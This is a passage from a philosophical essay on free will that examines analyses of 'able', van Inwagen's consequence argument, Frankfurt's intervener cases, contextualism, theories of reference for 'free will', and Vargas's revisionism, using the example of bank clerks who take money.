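Even then, the conditional analysis of "able" has trouble with another of Austin's examples, a golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried to hole the ball and failed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried. Yet she is annoyed with herself because she was able to hole it. A defender can answer by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court, but the specific ability only when she is at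 the line with a racket and a ball. The golfer may likewise have a general ability to hole easy putts without having had the specific ability to hole this one. This answer is consistent, but she was annoyed about missing this putt, which suggests she thought she could have holed it.

Lehrer's objection is stronger. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to make that choice, and so is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional analysis wrongly implies that he can take one. The example does not depend on determinism, so a compatibilist cannot dismiss it as assuming what the incompatibilist wants to prove.

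Donald Davidson tried to repair the analysis by replacing trying with having suitable desires and beliefs, but someone with the aversion cannot have the desire either. Christopher Peacocke added that the person's trying must be a possibility close to the way things are. But if the aversion is a passing mood, trying is a close possibility, and the person is still unable to touch the sweets while the mood lasts.

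The "new dispositionalists" compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. Similarly, they say, a person may keep an ability even when something would stop her from exercising it. Randolph Clarke replies that if the obstacle is there and she has no say in the matter, there is an ordinary sense in which she is unable to act. A natural worry is that the new dispositionalists have changed the subject. Ayer made the same complaint about philosophers who defined freedom as the consciousness of necessity. In this case, at least, the old dispute about "free" recurs as a dispute about "able".

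In a 1983 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Inwagen says that even a conditional analysis of ability with no counterexamples would do little for compatibilism. The analysis would be the compatibilist's central premise, and "premisses need to be defended". If an argument shows that determinism takes away people's abilities, it also shows that any analysis on which people keep them is false. But a good analysis would be very useful to a compatibilist who only wants to explain, to her own satisfaction, how abilities could exist in a deterministic world.

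### Which facts to hold fixed

The philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer thought that the truth of a "can" sentence depends on which facts the speaker is holding fixed. Lewis said that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system, but also that he couldn't, because he had never learned it. These statements don't conflict, because the speaker holds different facts fixed in each. Likewise, a woman whose bicycle has been stolen can ride a bicycle in the sense that she knows how, but can't in the sense that she has no bicycle to ride.

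This seems to reconcile the two sides. The willing clerk could leave the money relative to his health, his sanity and the layout of the bank, but he could not leave it relative to the entire past and the laws of nature. Ayer and van Inwagen would then both be right, and Balaguer's suspicion about "able" would be correct.

The theory has problems of its own. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis to mean that a person can do something, relative to certain facts, if doing it is logically compatible with them. But Garrett's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Donald Trump's being president, and it would be absurd to say that Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact. Choosing more relevant facts is not enough. A bad darts player who says "I am able to hit the bullseye" is wrong, even though it is quite possible that her next throw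 will hit it. Ability seems to require control over the outcome, which possibility alone does not provide.

James Van Cleve, whom Garrett quotes, has another objection. Suppose a man threatened by a crocodile asks whether he can get away. If no set of facts is better than any other, the only possible answer is that he can given some facts and can't given others. He would rightly be dissatisfied with this answer, because he wants to know whether anything he might try would work. The relevant facts for him are the crocodile's speed and the distance to the nearest tree.

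If someone is going to freeze in terror, it is already true that he will not escape, but we do not count that truth when we ask whether he can. Garrett gives the example of a president whom nobody will kill next year. It does not follow that nobody can, since someone may have the means and opportunity. Fatalists think it does, because they confuse "won't" with "can't".

Incompatibilists are not making this mistake, because they rely on facts about the past, which we often do count when judging what someone can do. If a lock jammed yesterday, nobody can open the door today. It is harder to decide whether to treat the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, like the jammed lock or like the truth about next year. Christian List, for example, would hold fixed all the facts about people and their choices, but not all the underlying physical details.

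So relativizing "able" to a set of facts settles less than it seemed to. Ayer and van Inwagen might agree about what the clerk could do relative to each set of facts and still disagree about which set we should consult before blaming him. That disagreement is not about the word "able", and asking them to list the facts makes it explicit.

### What a deliberating person counts as possible

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains "could" by comparing a person who is still deciding what to do to a simple planning program that looks for a route from its starting point to a goal. The program keeps a list of the states it has found a way to reach. It has to treat its own actions as available from the outset, or it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky thinks our sense of what we could do comes from a similar list, so a person who says she could reach some result means that she has found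 actions that would lead to it if she wanted to take them.

On this account, even a deterministic process of choosing has to work out what each of several options would lead to before it can pick the best one. So "I could jump off the cliff" may be true of someone who, as a matter of physics, will not jump. Yudkowsky also notices an ambiguity like Austin's: saying that someone could have a heart attack at any time is different from saying that he could have one at any time he wanted.

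This explains well why several things seem possible to a person who is deliberating, and why she need not regard this as an illusion if she becomes convinced of determinism. But as a definition of "able", it has the same weakness as the conditional analysis, because it contains the words "if she wanted". The man with the aversion knows a way to get a red sugar ball into his mouth but is unable to use it. A sceptic can also grant that the willing clerk was right to regard leaving the money as an option while he was deciding, and still ask whether this makes it fair to punish him afterwards.

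### The consequence argument

Incompatibilists have an argument that does not need the word "free". Carl Ginet published a version of this "consequence argument" in 1966 and van Inwagen another in 1975. The best-known version, from van Inwagen's book of 1983, uses the letter N as an abbreviation. "N*p*" means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The argument has two rules:

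- **Alpha:** if *p* is a necessary truth, such as a truth of arithmetic, then N*p*.
- **Beta:** if N*p*, and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*.

Beta, the rule that transfers our lack of choice from one fact to another, sounds right. If nobody has any choice about whether the dam bursts, or about whether the village floods if the dam bursts, then nobody seems to have any choice about whether the village floods.

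Let *P₀* be a complete description of the world at some time in the distant past, *L* a statement of all the laws of nature, and *P* the sentence "the willing clerk takes the money". The argument, as Sekatskaya and Schurz set it out, then runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, if *P₀* and *L* are both true, then *P* is true. (This is what determinism says.)
2. So, necessarily, if *P₀*, then if *L* then *P*.
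3. N(if *P₀*, then if *L* then *P*), by Alpha.
4. N*P₀*, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(if *L* then *P*), by Beta from 3 and 4.
6. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. N*P*, by Beta from 5 and 6.

So nobody, including the clerk, ever had a choice about whether the clerk took the money, and the same reasoning applies to everything anyone does. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, notes that this conclusion is slightly weaker than incompatibilism. The conclusion is that either determinism is in fact false or nobody has such choices, whereas incompatibilism is a claim about every possible world.

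Critics have mostly attacked Beta. Thomas McKay and David Johnson consider a fair coin that Sally could toss but doesn't. Nobody has a choice about the fact that it does not land heads, or about the fact that it does not land tails, because Sally could not ensure either result by tossing it. But Sally does have a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, because she could toss it. Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about either of two facts, nobody has a choice about their combination, and here that is false.

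Van Inwagen conceded that Beta was invalid as he had stated it, and changed the definition of N. Roughly, a person now has a choice about a fact if she could do something that *might* make it otherwise. Sally could toss the coin and it might land heads, so her case is no longer a counterexample to Beta. Other philosophers replace Alpha and Beta with the single rule that if nobody has a choice about *p*, and *p* entails *q*, then nobody has a choice about *q*. The coin is not a counterexample to this rule either. Philosophers still disagree about what "has a choice about" means. On the most popular interpretation, a person has a choice about a fact if she could do something such that it would then be false. Waldrop argues that this conflicts with the usual verdicts on Sally's coin, given a widely accepted principle about "if" sentences.

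Sekatskaya and Schurz think that compatibilists need not reject Beta, if someone can state it properly, because they can reject step 4 or step 6. Suppose the clerk had left the money. In a deterministic world with the same laws, the past would then have had to be different all the way back. Compatibilists who accept this say that he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, *P₀* would have been false, and so they reject step 4. Lewis preferred to say that the past would have been the same until just before the decision, when some small event would have broken one of our laws. On that view, step 6 is false. Neither view implies that the clerk could have reached back and altered the past, or that he could have broken a law of nature with his own hands. (A libertarian can accept both steps and deny that determinism is true.)

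Incompatibilists think this is a weak sense of having a choice. They find it odd to say that a bank clerk had a choice about the state of the world in 1900 just because that state would have been different if he had kept his hands still. Compatibilists can reply that the clerk only needed to keep his hands still, and did not also have to arrange a suitable past. Each side can identify the step they disagree about and explain why, which people who are only arguing about a word usually can't do. Because they can do this without using the word "free", it is hard to believe Hume's claim that the whole controversy is about words.

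### Duty, fault and desert

Van Inwagen is ambivalent about the phrase "moral responsibility". "He is responsible for his daughter's education" normally means that he has a duty to provide it. "He is responsible for his daughter's poor education" means that it is his fault that she is badly educated. Van Inwagen remembers a distinguished historian of science saying that his parents had taught him responsibility, and that no magical power of free will had given it to him. But his parents had taught him to recognise his duties, whereas the dispute about free will is about fault.

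He thinks this confusion is rare. A more harmful ambiguity concerns blame itself. Free-will sceptics such as Pereboom mainly want to deny basic desert. On Pereboom's definition, which Morris quotes, a person is responsible for a wrong action in this sense if she would deserve blame for it, provided she understood that it was wrong, just because she did it. The good that blaming her might do does not come into it. On a forward-looking view such as Schlick's, that good is the whole point. So a speaker who says that the willing clerk is responsible may mean any of several things:

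| What "the clerk is responsible" may mean | Would a sceptic such as Pereboom have to deny it? |
|---|---|
| Looking after the drawer was his job | No |
| Blaming or punishing him would do some good | No |
| He deserves blame simply for taking the money | Yes |

Morris concludes that a dispute between a compatibilist and an incompatibilist is verbal whenever the compatibilist uses "responsible" in a weaker sense than Pereboom's. He uses "weak compatibilism" for the view that people in a deterministic world can make conscious choices and act on them without undue pressure, and he expects nearly all incompatibilists to agree with it. Morris notes that John Fischer's stronger version keeps an element of retribution, and that Pereboom treats it as the model of the view he opposes.

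Replacing "responsible" with "deserves" helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Manuel Vargas, whose view is close to compatibilism, agreed with Pereboom that basic desert was exactly the sense that mattered, but Pereboom replied that it was not clear they meant the same thing. McKenna says he has "no clear sense" of what anyone in the debate means by desert.

Morris's remedy is to equate desert with being open to retribution, the idea he meant to isolate with his story of the all-knowing judge. This makes the word definite, but perhaps too narrow. Someone might say that a wrongdoer deserves resentment and nothing worse. Morris thinks that anyone who says this must explain what makes a person a proper target of resentment, if it isn't partly that punishing them would be right. That does not seem very hard to explain. A bride may think that her friend deserves her anger for missing the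 wedding without thinking that anybody ought to punish her. So a sceptic who rejects punishment for its own sake still has to say whether he rejects this kind of anger too.

### Frankfurt's unused intervener

Many everyday excuses, such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it", connect blame with ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), these excuses rely on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. If the principle is true, an argument that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise is also an argument that it rules out moral responsibility.

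In *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that it is false that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. One of his cases involves a threat that has no effect on what the threatened person does. Suppose a bank clerk has already decided to hand the money to her accomplice when he pulls out a gun for the cameras and, being nervous, really means to use it. The gun does not excuse her, because we excuse people for giving in to a threat only if the threat is what moves them to act, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains. But this is not a decisive counterexample to the principle, because she could still have refused, at the risk of being shot.

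Frankfurt imagines a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather keep this hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to decide, and will intervene to change the decision only if Jones is going to decide against the action. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt argues that circumstances can make an action unavoidable without helping to bring it about.

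According to the course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, the "flicker" objection is that Jones had a tiny alternative, because he could at least have given the sign that would have prompted Black to step in. Frankfurt answers that such a sign is at most a precursor of a decision, and too slight to carry any moral weight. Alvarez objects more radically in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*. She argues that the case is inconsistent with what it is for someone to act, because it requires that Black could cause Jones to perform an action that Jones cannot avoid performing. New dispositionalists say that Jones kept the ability to do otherwise despite Black's presence, just as a glass packed in styrofoam stays fragile. Jones did keep the general ability but lost the specific one, so the argument about responsibility has become one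 about the meaning of "able", with the answer depending partly on which ability "could" refers to in the principle.

Frankfurt's case would not help a compatibilist much even if it worked. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer pointed out that someone can accept the case and still think that responsibility is incompatible with determinism. One reason to think so is that Black never does anything to Jones, whereas in a deterministic world the distant past leads to Jones's decision.

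### The starved cat

Van Inwagen thinks that he can get from fault to ability without Frankfurt's principle. Suppose that he goes on holiday and comes home to find that his cat has starved. It is Henry's fault, because Henry had promised to feed it and went to stay with the President at Camp David instead. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If something is a person's fault, there is something that he did not do and should have done.
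2. If he should have done it, then "you should do it" would have been the right answer if he had asked for advice while he was deciding.
3. That answer is right only if he was able to do it.
4. So if something is a person's fault, he was at some point able to act otherwise than he did.

It follows that if nobody is ever able to act otherwise, nothing is anybody's fault, including the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade.

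The first step is plausible because causing a death is not enough to be at fault for it. If Henry had unknowingly brought home a virus that was harmless to people and fatal to cats, the cat's death would not have been his fault. To support the third step, van Inwagen imagines that he has a couple of hundred dollars in the bank and asks a friend where to take someone for dinner that night. The friend recommends a restaurant in Paris, and stands by the recommendation even after admitting that going there is out of the question.

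The words "at some point" matter. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who is sent to 778 Dowling Street but goes to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. The driver had taken methamphetamine, and a doctor testifies that he could not have remembered the address. He was unable to drive to the right place, but we blame him because he was able not to take the drug.

To test the argument against Frankfurt's example, van Inwagen adds Nellie the Nefarious Neurosurgeon. She wants Henry to go to Camp David, and if he decides to stay at home, she will manipulate his brain to reverse the decision. Henry decides to go without her help. Van Inwagen thinks that, with Nellie in the background, "you should stay at home and feed the cat" is no longer the right answer to Henry's question, because an adviser who knew about her could hardly recommend something he knew Henry was unable to do. So Nellie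 is not a counterexample to the third step.

This is consistent, but it seems to let Henry off too lightly. He abandoned the cat for the same reasons as before, and he had never heard of Nellie. Van Inwagen could say that Henry should at least have *decided* to stay, which he was able to do because Nellie would have interfered only after he had decided. We may then still blame him. This would not work against Black, who steps in before there is any decision.

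The larger question is which sense of "able" the third step requires. People who ask for advice expect the adviser to consider their money, their promises and the distance to Paris, but not the state of the world in 1900. An adviser who was certain that Henry would ignore him could still be right to say "stay at home and feed the cat", because advice that Henry won't follow is not pointless in the way that advice he can't follow is. The conditional analysis also fits van Inwagen's verdict on Nellie. With Nellie, Henry would not have stayed even if he had decided to, so he was unable to stay. Without Nellie, he would have stayed if he had decided to, even in a deterministic world.

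A compatibilist can therefore accept the argument from fault to ability and still deny that determinism makes anyone blameless. To rule this out, van Inwagen also needs the consequence argument, and the compatibilist will reject its step 4 or step 6. The dispute comes down to whether the past and the laws of nature stop Henry from feeding the cat, just as Nellie would stop him, or only ensure that he won't feed it.

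### Choosing between the substitutes

"Could have done otherwise" is hardly clearer than "free", because people can use it to agree or disagree without noticing that they mean different things. "Able" is better, but only when the speaker says which facts she is holding fixed. Otherwise, a philosopher who defines ability by what a person would do if he tried and one who holds the whole past fixed will argue about "able" just as they argued about "free".

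"Responsible" by itself may be worse than "free", since it can also refer to a person's duties. "Fault" is clearer and is enough for the argument about the cat. But someone can be at fault without deserving to suffer for it, so a sceptic and a compatibilist who agree about fault may still disagree about punishment. To find out, we can ask them whether the person deserves to suffer. Nobody may be able to explain "deserves to suffer" in simpler terms, but most people understand it well enough to care whether someone does.

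Ayer and a sceptic could put their question about the willing clerk this way. If a man would have left the money had he decided to, but the past and the laws of nature ensured that he would not decide to, does he deserve to suffer for taking it?

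## The case for keeping the word "free"

If the substitutes for "free" are clear only after some explanation, a defender of the word can reasonably ask why "free" should not be explained too. She might add that a word can name something real even if most people who use it have false beliefs about it. And judges, journalists and parents will go on saying "free" whatever philosophers decide, which is a reason to argue about what it should mean.

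### Free from what, and to do what

Political philosophers often distinguish "negative" freedom, roughly freedom *from* interference, from "positive" freedom, the freedom *to* do or become something. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that these are two parts of a single relation, in which a person is always free *from* some obstacle *to do* something, and that speakers leave a part out only when the context supplies it. "Smith is free to leave the country" does not mention an obstacle, but whether it is true depends on whether the obstacle in question is the law, a promise Smith made to stay, or the price of a ticket. "Free beer" also fits, because people are free to drink the beer without the usual demand for payment.

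MacCallum thought we should stop asking whose concept of freedom is correct, because people share one concept and disagree about who the agent is, what counts as an obstacle, and what the agent might do. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, the historian Quentin Skinner describes the belief in a single formula of this kind as one of the most widely accepted claims in discussions of liberty.

We can use the pattern on the three bank clerks by asking whether each was free to leave the money in the drawer, and naming the obstacle each time:

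| | Free from threats? | Free from an irresistible urge? | Free from causes that settled what the clerk would do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened clerk | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsive clerk | Yes | No | No |
| Willing clerk | Yes | Yes | No |

Ayer and Coyne could both accept every entry in the table, so the word "free" does no harm here. Saying that the compulsive clerk was not free from his urge treats the urge as an obstacle to him rather than as part of him, a choice that the word "free" alone hides. Hobbes would have said that the urge was the clerk's will. MacCallum suspected that a major source of confusion about free will was unclarity about which "self" is supposed to be free.

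He also remarked that it is notoriously difficult to see chains of causes as constraints on the will. The last column of the table lists them as constraints anyway, and a compatibilist may complain that this concedes too much to the sceptic. The clerk's past did not block his way to the drawer, as a locked door would have.

The pattern is also awkward for some sceptics. The Open University reports that Isaiah Berlin, whose distinction between two concepts of liberty MacCallum was attacking, replied that some cases of freedom do not have three parts. A man struggling against his chains may want only to be rid of them, with no plan for what to do next. Galen Strawson's complaint about the willing clerk fits the pattern even less well. Strawson thinks the clerk did not make himself the sort of person he is, not that anything stopped him from leaving the money. We could say that the clerk was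 not free from his upbringing to be the ultimate source of his actions, but Strawson thinks nobody could be the ultimate source of their actions, whatever their upbringing, so the upbringing is not an obstacle that anyone could remove.

### Contrastivism

In the Wireless Philosophy video *Contrastivism #2 (Free Will)*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong says that to call something free is generally to say that no relevant barrier prevents it, and that the relevant barrier changes from one case to another. A restaurant table is free if nobody has reserved it, and the bread rolls are free if they cost nothing. Similarly, an action can be free from constraints such as coercion, compulsion and ignorance without being free from causation. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks both kinds of freedom are legitimate. Metaphysicians who wonder whether human beings are exempt from the laws of physics are interested in freedom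 from causation, while ethicists who wonder who deserves blame are interested in freedom from constraint. He thinks the two sides have nothing left to disagree about if each accepts that the other's concept is legitimate.

This view is called contrastivism because it treats a claim about freedom as incomplete until we say what we are contrasting the action with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives Sinnott-Armstrong's example of Al, an alcoholic who drinks whisky at eight in the evening. Al may have been free to drink whisky rather than wine, and to drink it at eight rather than at nine, but not free to drink whisky rather than something non-alcoholic. The compulsive clerk, too, may have been free to take the small notes rather than the large ones, but not free to steal rather than go home empty-handed. These answers are more accurate than a plain yes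 or no. They would also let us blame the clerk for part of what he did, for instance if he emptied the drawer when a single note would have satisfied the urge.

Baumann (2013), in *Contrastivism in Philosophy*, reviews the book where Sinnott-Armstrong defended contrastivism about freedom. He points out that many of the freedoms the view recognizes are trivial, such as a prisoner's freedom to bang his head against the left wall of his cell rather than the right one. Contrastivists still have to say which freedoms are worth caring about. Baumann also suspects that "freedom" is ambiguous between freedom from different barriers. That would be little reason to drop the word, because an ambiguous word is harmless once the speaker says which meaning she intends.

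Baumann's doubt about van Inwagen's consequence argument is more serious. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks classic arguments for incompatibilism shift from one kind of barrier to another. Baumann doubts that van Inwagen's argument does, and he seems to be right. The argument does not use the word "free", so using the word more carefully would not weaken it.

Sinnott-Armstrong's attempt to reconcile the two sides also favours one of them. According to the encyclopedia, he denies in his academic work that any one kind of constraint is *the* relevant one, and so does not take sides between responsibility sceptics and their opponents. In the video, however, he says that freedom from constraint is what matters for blame. He argues that we can tell when someone was coerced or compelled, whereas if responsibility required freedom from causation, we could never tell who was responsible. A sceptic can accept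 this conditional but conclude that if we cannot tell whether anybody deserves to suffer, we should hesitate to make people suffer, not adopt a standard because it is easier to apply. Freedom from constraint is a legitimate concept, but it does not settle whether anybody deserves to suffer, which is the question the sceptic cares about most.

### Whether context can set the distant past aside

In *Freedom in Context* (2001), the philosopher John Hawthorne suggested, without endorsing the idea, that which causes matter depends on the conversation. This view is known as contextualism. As Marcus Willaschek explains it in *Non-Relativist Contextualism about Free Will* (2010), a person acts freely only if her action is free from causal explanations beyond her control, apart from those that we are *properly ignoring*. When a bank manager discusses the thefts, he ignores the state of the world in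 1900, so he can truly say that the willing clerk took the money freely. He can't ignore the robber, so he can't truly say the same of the threatened clerk. In a seminar on determinism, people do attend to the distant past, so it is false there that any of the clerks acted freely. The manager and the people in the seminar can both be right.

Willaschek reports three objections by Richard Feldman:

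- If the truth of "she acted freely" depended on context in this way, ordinary speakers should be able to see that the manager and the seminar do not disagree, just as they see that "it is raining" in one town does not contradict "it is not raining" in another. But most people would think that the two are contradicting each other.
- Contextualism hands victory to the incompatibilists, because the distant past always comes up in a philosophical discussion of free will.
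- Hawthorne states only a necessary condition for freedom, so he does not tell us how a free action differs from a random one.

Romy Jaster, in *Contextualizing Free Will* (2020), adds that Hawthorne gives no evidence from ordinary speech that "free" depends on context, and that the words "beyond her control" assume the compatibilist's view of control. She supplies such evidence with stories that do not mention determinism. In one, Carl, a 22-year-old gang member, beats up a man who has exchanged glances with his girlfriend. The judge gives him three years and says he was free to walk out of the bar. A few days later, Carl's social worker explains that violence is all he has ever known and says he wasn't free to walk out. Both remarks sound right in their settings.

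Jaster thinks that the judge and the social worker are both right. On her account, a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, and Jaster follows Kratzer in thinking that speakers hold different facts fixed when they say "could". The judge is considering that nobody egged Carl on, while the social worker is also considering his poor control over his temper. Jaster has shown that people switch between sets of facts even before anyone mentions physics, which is a good answer to the charge that philosophers invented contextualism. As with "able", however, the court still needs to know which facts should determine Carl's sentence.

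The speakers' attention cannot settle this. If it could, the willing clerk's lawyer could make it false that his client acted freely by lecturing the jury on the laws of nature. Hawthorne can reply that the jury may *properly* ignore the lecture, but then he needs to explain why. If his reason is that the distant past has nothing to do with blame, he is relying on a claim that compatibilists accept and sceptics deny.

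Willaschek answers the lawyer better. He builds on Steven Rieber's proposal that a person acts freely only when she is the "original cause" of what she does. We can truly say that lightning was the original cause of a fire, although the lightning itself had causes. Rieber thought this statement becomes false once someone draws attention to those causes. Willaschek instead ties the standard for being an original cause to established social practices, such as holding people responsible or giving scientific explanations. Whether the willing clerk was the original cause of the theft, in the sense needed for free will, depends on the practice of holding people responsible, so the lawyer can't change the standard by mentioning physics.

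The proposal fits the solicitor's question about the client who is changing her will, because the solicitor's job determines which causes matter. But a sceptic thinks that people who hold one another responsible are ignoring something they ought to consider, so she will not be satisfied to hear that ignoring it is part of the practice. Willaschek says that he is not trying to win over incompatibilists. So context can justify ignoring the distant past when we ask whether somebody bullied the client, but not when we ask whether we should blame and punish people as we do.

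### Witches and robot cats

Suppose most people believe they have a libertarian power, but nobody has it. Whether this means free will does not exist depends on how the phrase "free will" gets its reference.

On the *descriptive* view of reference, a word refers to whatever fits the description people associate with it. If a witch is a person who has made a pact with Satan, then nobody is a witch, including the women whose neighbours accused them. On the *causal-historical* view, people first apply a word to some examples, and others pick it up from them. The word refers to whatever kind of thing the examples belong to, even if everybody is wrong about what that kind is like. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all the things we call cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought we should conclude that cats are robots, not that there are no cats.

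In *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, Kelly McCormick (2022) credits Mark Heller with the suggestion that "free will" might work like "cat". We would then begin with clear examples of free action, perhaps including the willing clerk's theft, and look for what they have in common. If that turned out to be an ability that could exist in a deterministic world, people who thought free will was something more would have been mistaken about it.

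Balaguer's example of Martian remote control is a problem for the comparison. Cats could turn out to be under Martian control, but our choices could not turn out to be both free and under Martian control. Apparently the phrase "free will" includes some description, if only that nobody else controls our choices. This is much weaker than requiring our choices to be independent of all earlier causes, but it suggests that examples alone do not fix what "free will" refers to.

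In *Bound* (2015), Shaun Nichols argues that "free will" is ambiguous. The term can refer either to something that fits the usual description of free will or to whatever the usual examples involve. Nichols agrees with the sceptics that ordinary people are wrong to think that their choices are undetermined, since they assume without reason that they would notice if something determined their choices. But he thinks it does not follow that everyone who says free will exists is wrong. He charitably interprets Galen Strawson, who says that it doesn't exist, as using the term in the first way, and Manuel Vargas, who says that it exists but isn't what we thought, as using it in the second. According to Nichols, both speak truly, and we may adopt either convention, reasonably letting practical interests guide the choice.

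McCormick uses "eliminativist" for someone who says that free will does not exist, and "preservationist" for someone who says that it does, though it may differ from what people have believed. The eliminativist Gregg Caruso accepts Nichols's framework for the sake of argument, but thinks that "free will" refers to nothing on either of its conventions. McCormick illustrates how a word can fail to refer with an example about the early chemist Johann Becher. If Becher had pointed to some rust and some smoke and named whatever they had in common "phlogiston", he would have named nothing, because no substance leaves both rusting metal and burning wood.

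Caruso thinks the people who introduced the phrase "free will" were pointing to the feeling that their choices were up to them. People who never had that feeling would probably not have coined the phrase, and libertarians have often appealed to that feeling. The phrase is also very old, and Caruso thinks it unlikely that its first users meant anything as theoretical as responsiveness to reasons. He argues that the feeling presents our choices as undetermined, which they are not, and concludes that the phrase has never referred to anything.

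McCormick answers that if the first users only pointed, they pointed at whatever was going on when they felt free. That would include people weighing their options and acting on the result, which really happens. Caruso can claim they referred to nothing only by adding that they meant *undetermined* choices. But that is a description, and the causal-historical view was supposed to work without descriptions, so he has gone back to the descriptive convention without saying so. She adds that even if the first attempt did fail, people could keep using the same words by attaching them to the nearest real thing.

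The argument about pointing is a good one. But the suggestion that we could try again concedes a lot to Caruso, because if we can attach a word to something new, we can also retire it. McCormick needs a reason to prefer keeping the word, and she gives a moral one.

### Anne, Yulia and the tribunal

McCormick argues that Nichols's tolerance of both conventions is unacceptable when lives depend on the word. She imagines Anne, a village healer at a time of witch-burning. A scholar who uses "witch" for women with inherited knowledge of medicinal plants says that witches exist and that Anne is one. Anne's friend, using the descriptive convention, says that there are no witches. On Nichols's view both statements may be true, but the scholar's could get Anne burned. McCormick thinks that everyone should adopt the friend's convention, because saving Anne matters more than learning about herbs.

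McCormick thinks a similar comparison favours keeping free will. In her example, Vlad, an autocrat, has invaded a neighbouring country and deliberately bombed hospitals and schools. His troops assaulted Yulia, and an air strike killed her only child. She tells an international tribunal that he freely ordered these things and is to blame. Vlad's lawyers reply that he did not choose his genes or his brutal upbringing, and so is not free in the sense required to deserve punishment. The tribunal cannot find him both innocent and guilty. McCormick says it should side with Yulia, because we ought to care more about protecting and defending victims than about sparing wrongdoers a harm they may not deserve. She challenges eliminativists to say how they would explain to Yulia that Vlad will go unpunished.

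This is a fair challenge, and sceptics are sometimes too quick to discuss wrongdoers without mentioning the people they have hurt. But the tribunal does not need a theory of reference. If everyone in the courtroom stopped saying "free", Yulia could still say that nobody forced Vlad, that he knew what he was ordering, and that he did her a terrible wrong. His lawyers could accept all this and deny only that he deserves to suffer for its own sake. The judges would then have to decide whether to punish a man who may not deserve it in that sense. McCormick thinks they should, and she may be right, but the reason would not be that "free will" refers to something.

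The comparison with Anne may also work against McCormick. Anne's friend was right to be cautious with a word that people used to justify harm, and people can use "he acted freely" that way too. McCormick replies that nobody suffers if we stop calling Anne a witch, whereas failing to hold Vlad responsible wrongs his victims again. Whether it wrongs them depends on what replaces punishment. Caruso and Pereboom would justify detaining dangerous people roughly as we justify quarantine, without claiming that they deserve it. A tribunal could also publicly condemn what Vlad did. Yulia might find that enough or find it insulting, and the meaning of "free will" seems unlikely to settle which.

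### Repairing the word

Vargas's own position, known as revisionism, does not depend on what "free will" refers to now. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he separates describing how people currently think about free will and responsibility from saying how they ought to think about them. He finds libertarian elements in ordinary thinking and sees no good reason to believe that we have the powers they require, so he recommends giving up those elements. He would keep the words "free will" for a capacity that people do have, which is to recognise moral considerations and act on them. In his view, our practices of praise and blame are justified because, over time, they help people develop and use that capacity.

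Vargas's view resembles Schlick's theory that we blame people in order to influence them. But Vargas looks for the benefits in the practice as a whole, not in each act of blame. He can therefore allow us to blame a Roman emperor whose conduct nobody can now improve. Campbell had raised such cases as one of his objections to Schlick.

On Vargas's account, the willing clerk acted of his own free will because he could recognise that stealing was wrong and act accordingly. The compulsive clerk recognised that it was wrong but could not act accordingly. The threatened clerk could probably do both, so she needs a different excuse, namely that handing over the money was not wrong in her situation. This account is tidier than a list of constraints that includes both threats and compulsions.

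Someone might defend arguing over the word "free" as well as repairing it. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell describe "metalinguistic negotiation", in which people argue about how to use a word by using it. One example, from Peter Ludlow, is a debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. The callers may agree about how fast he ran and how he trained. They may even mean different things by "athlete", so that their claims don't contradict each other. But they still disagree about whether a horse should be on a list of great athletes, and saying "he was an athlete" is a way of arguing that one should.

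Ayer and a sceptic may be doing the same when they argue about whether the willing clerk was free. Even if they agreed about everything else, the word would still matter because newspaper readers draw conclusions from it. Ayer could be arguing that readers should keep holding a thief responsible when they learn that he acted freely, and the sceptic that they should stop.

Matthieu Queloz argues in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025) that we can ask for reasons to use one concept rather than another, and that we should look for them in the needs the concept serves. He includes free will among the contested ideas that this approach can help with. Many concepts link facts about the world to reasons for doing things, and "free" links facts such as the absence of a gun to conclusions about blame. A sceptic wants to break the link, while Vargas wants to keep it but change some of what people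 believe when they rely on it. Queloz also thinks that a vague or superficial concept is sometimes just what we need. Perhaps a court needs to know only whether the clerk understood what he was doing and whether anybody forced him, and would judge worse if it inquired further. But a sceptic will ask whether the need is a good one, since a society might need a concept of desert in order to feel comfortable about its prisons.

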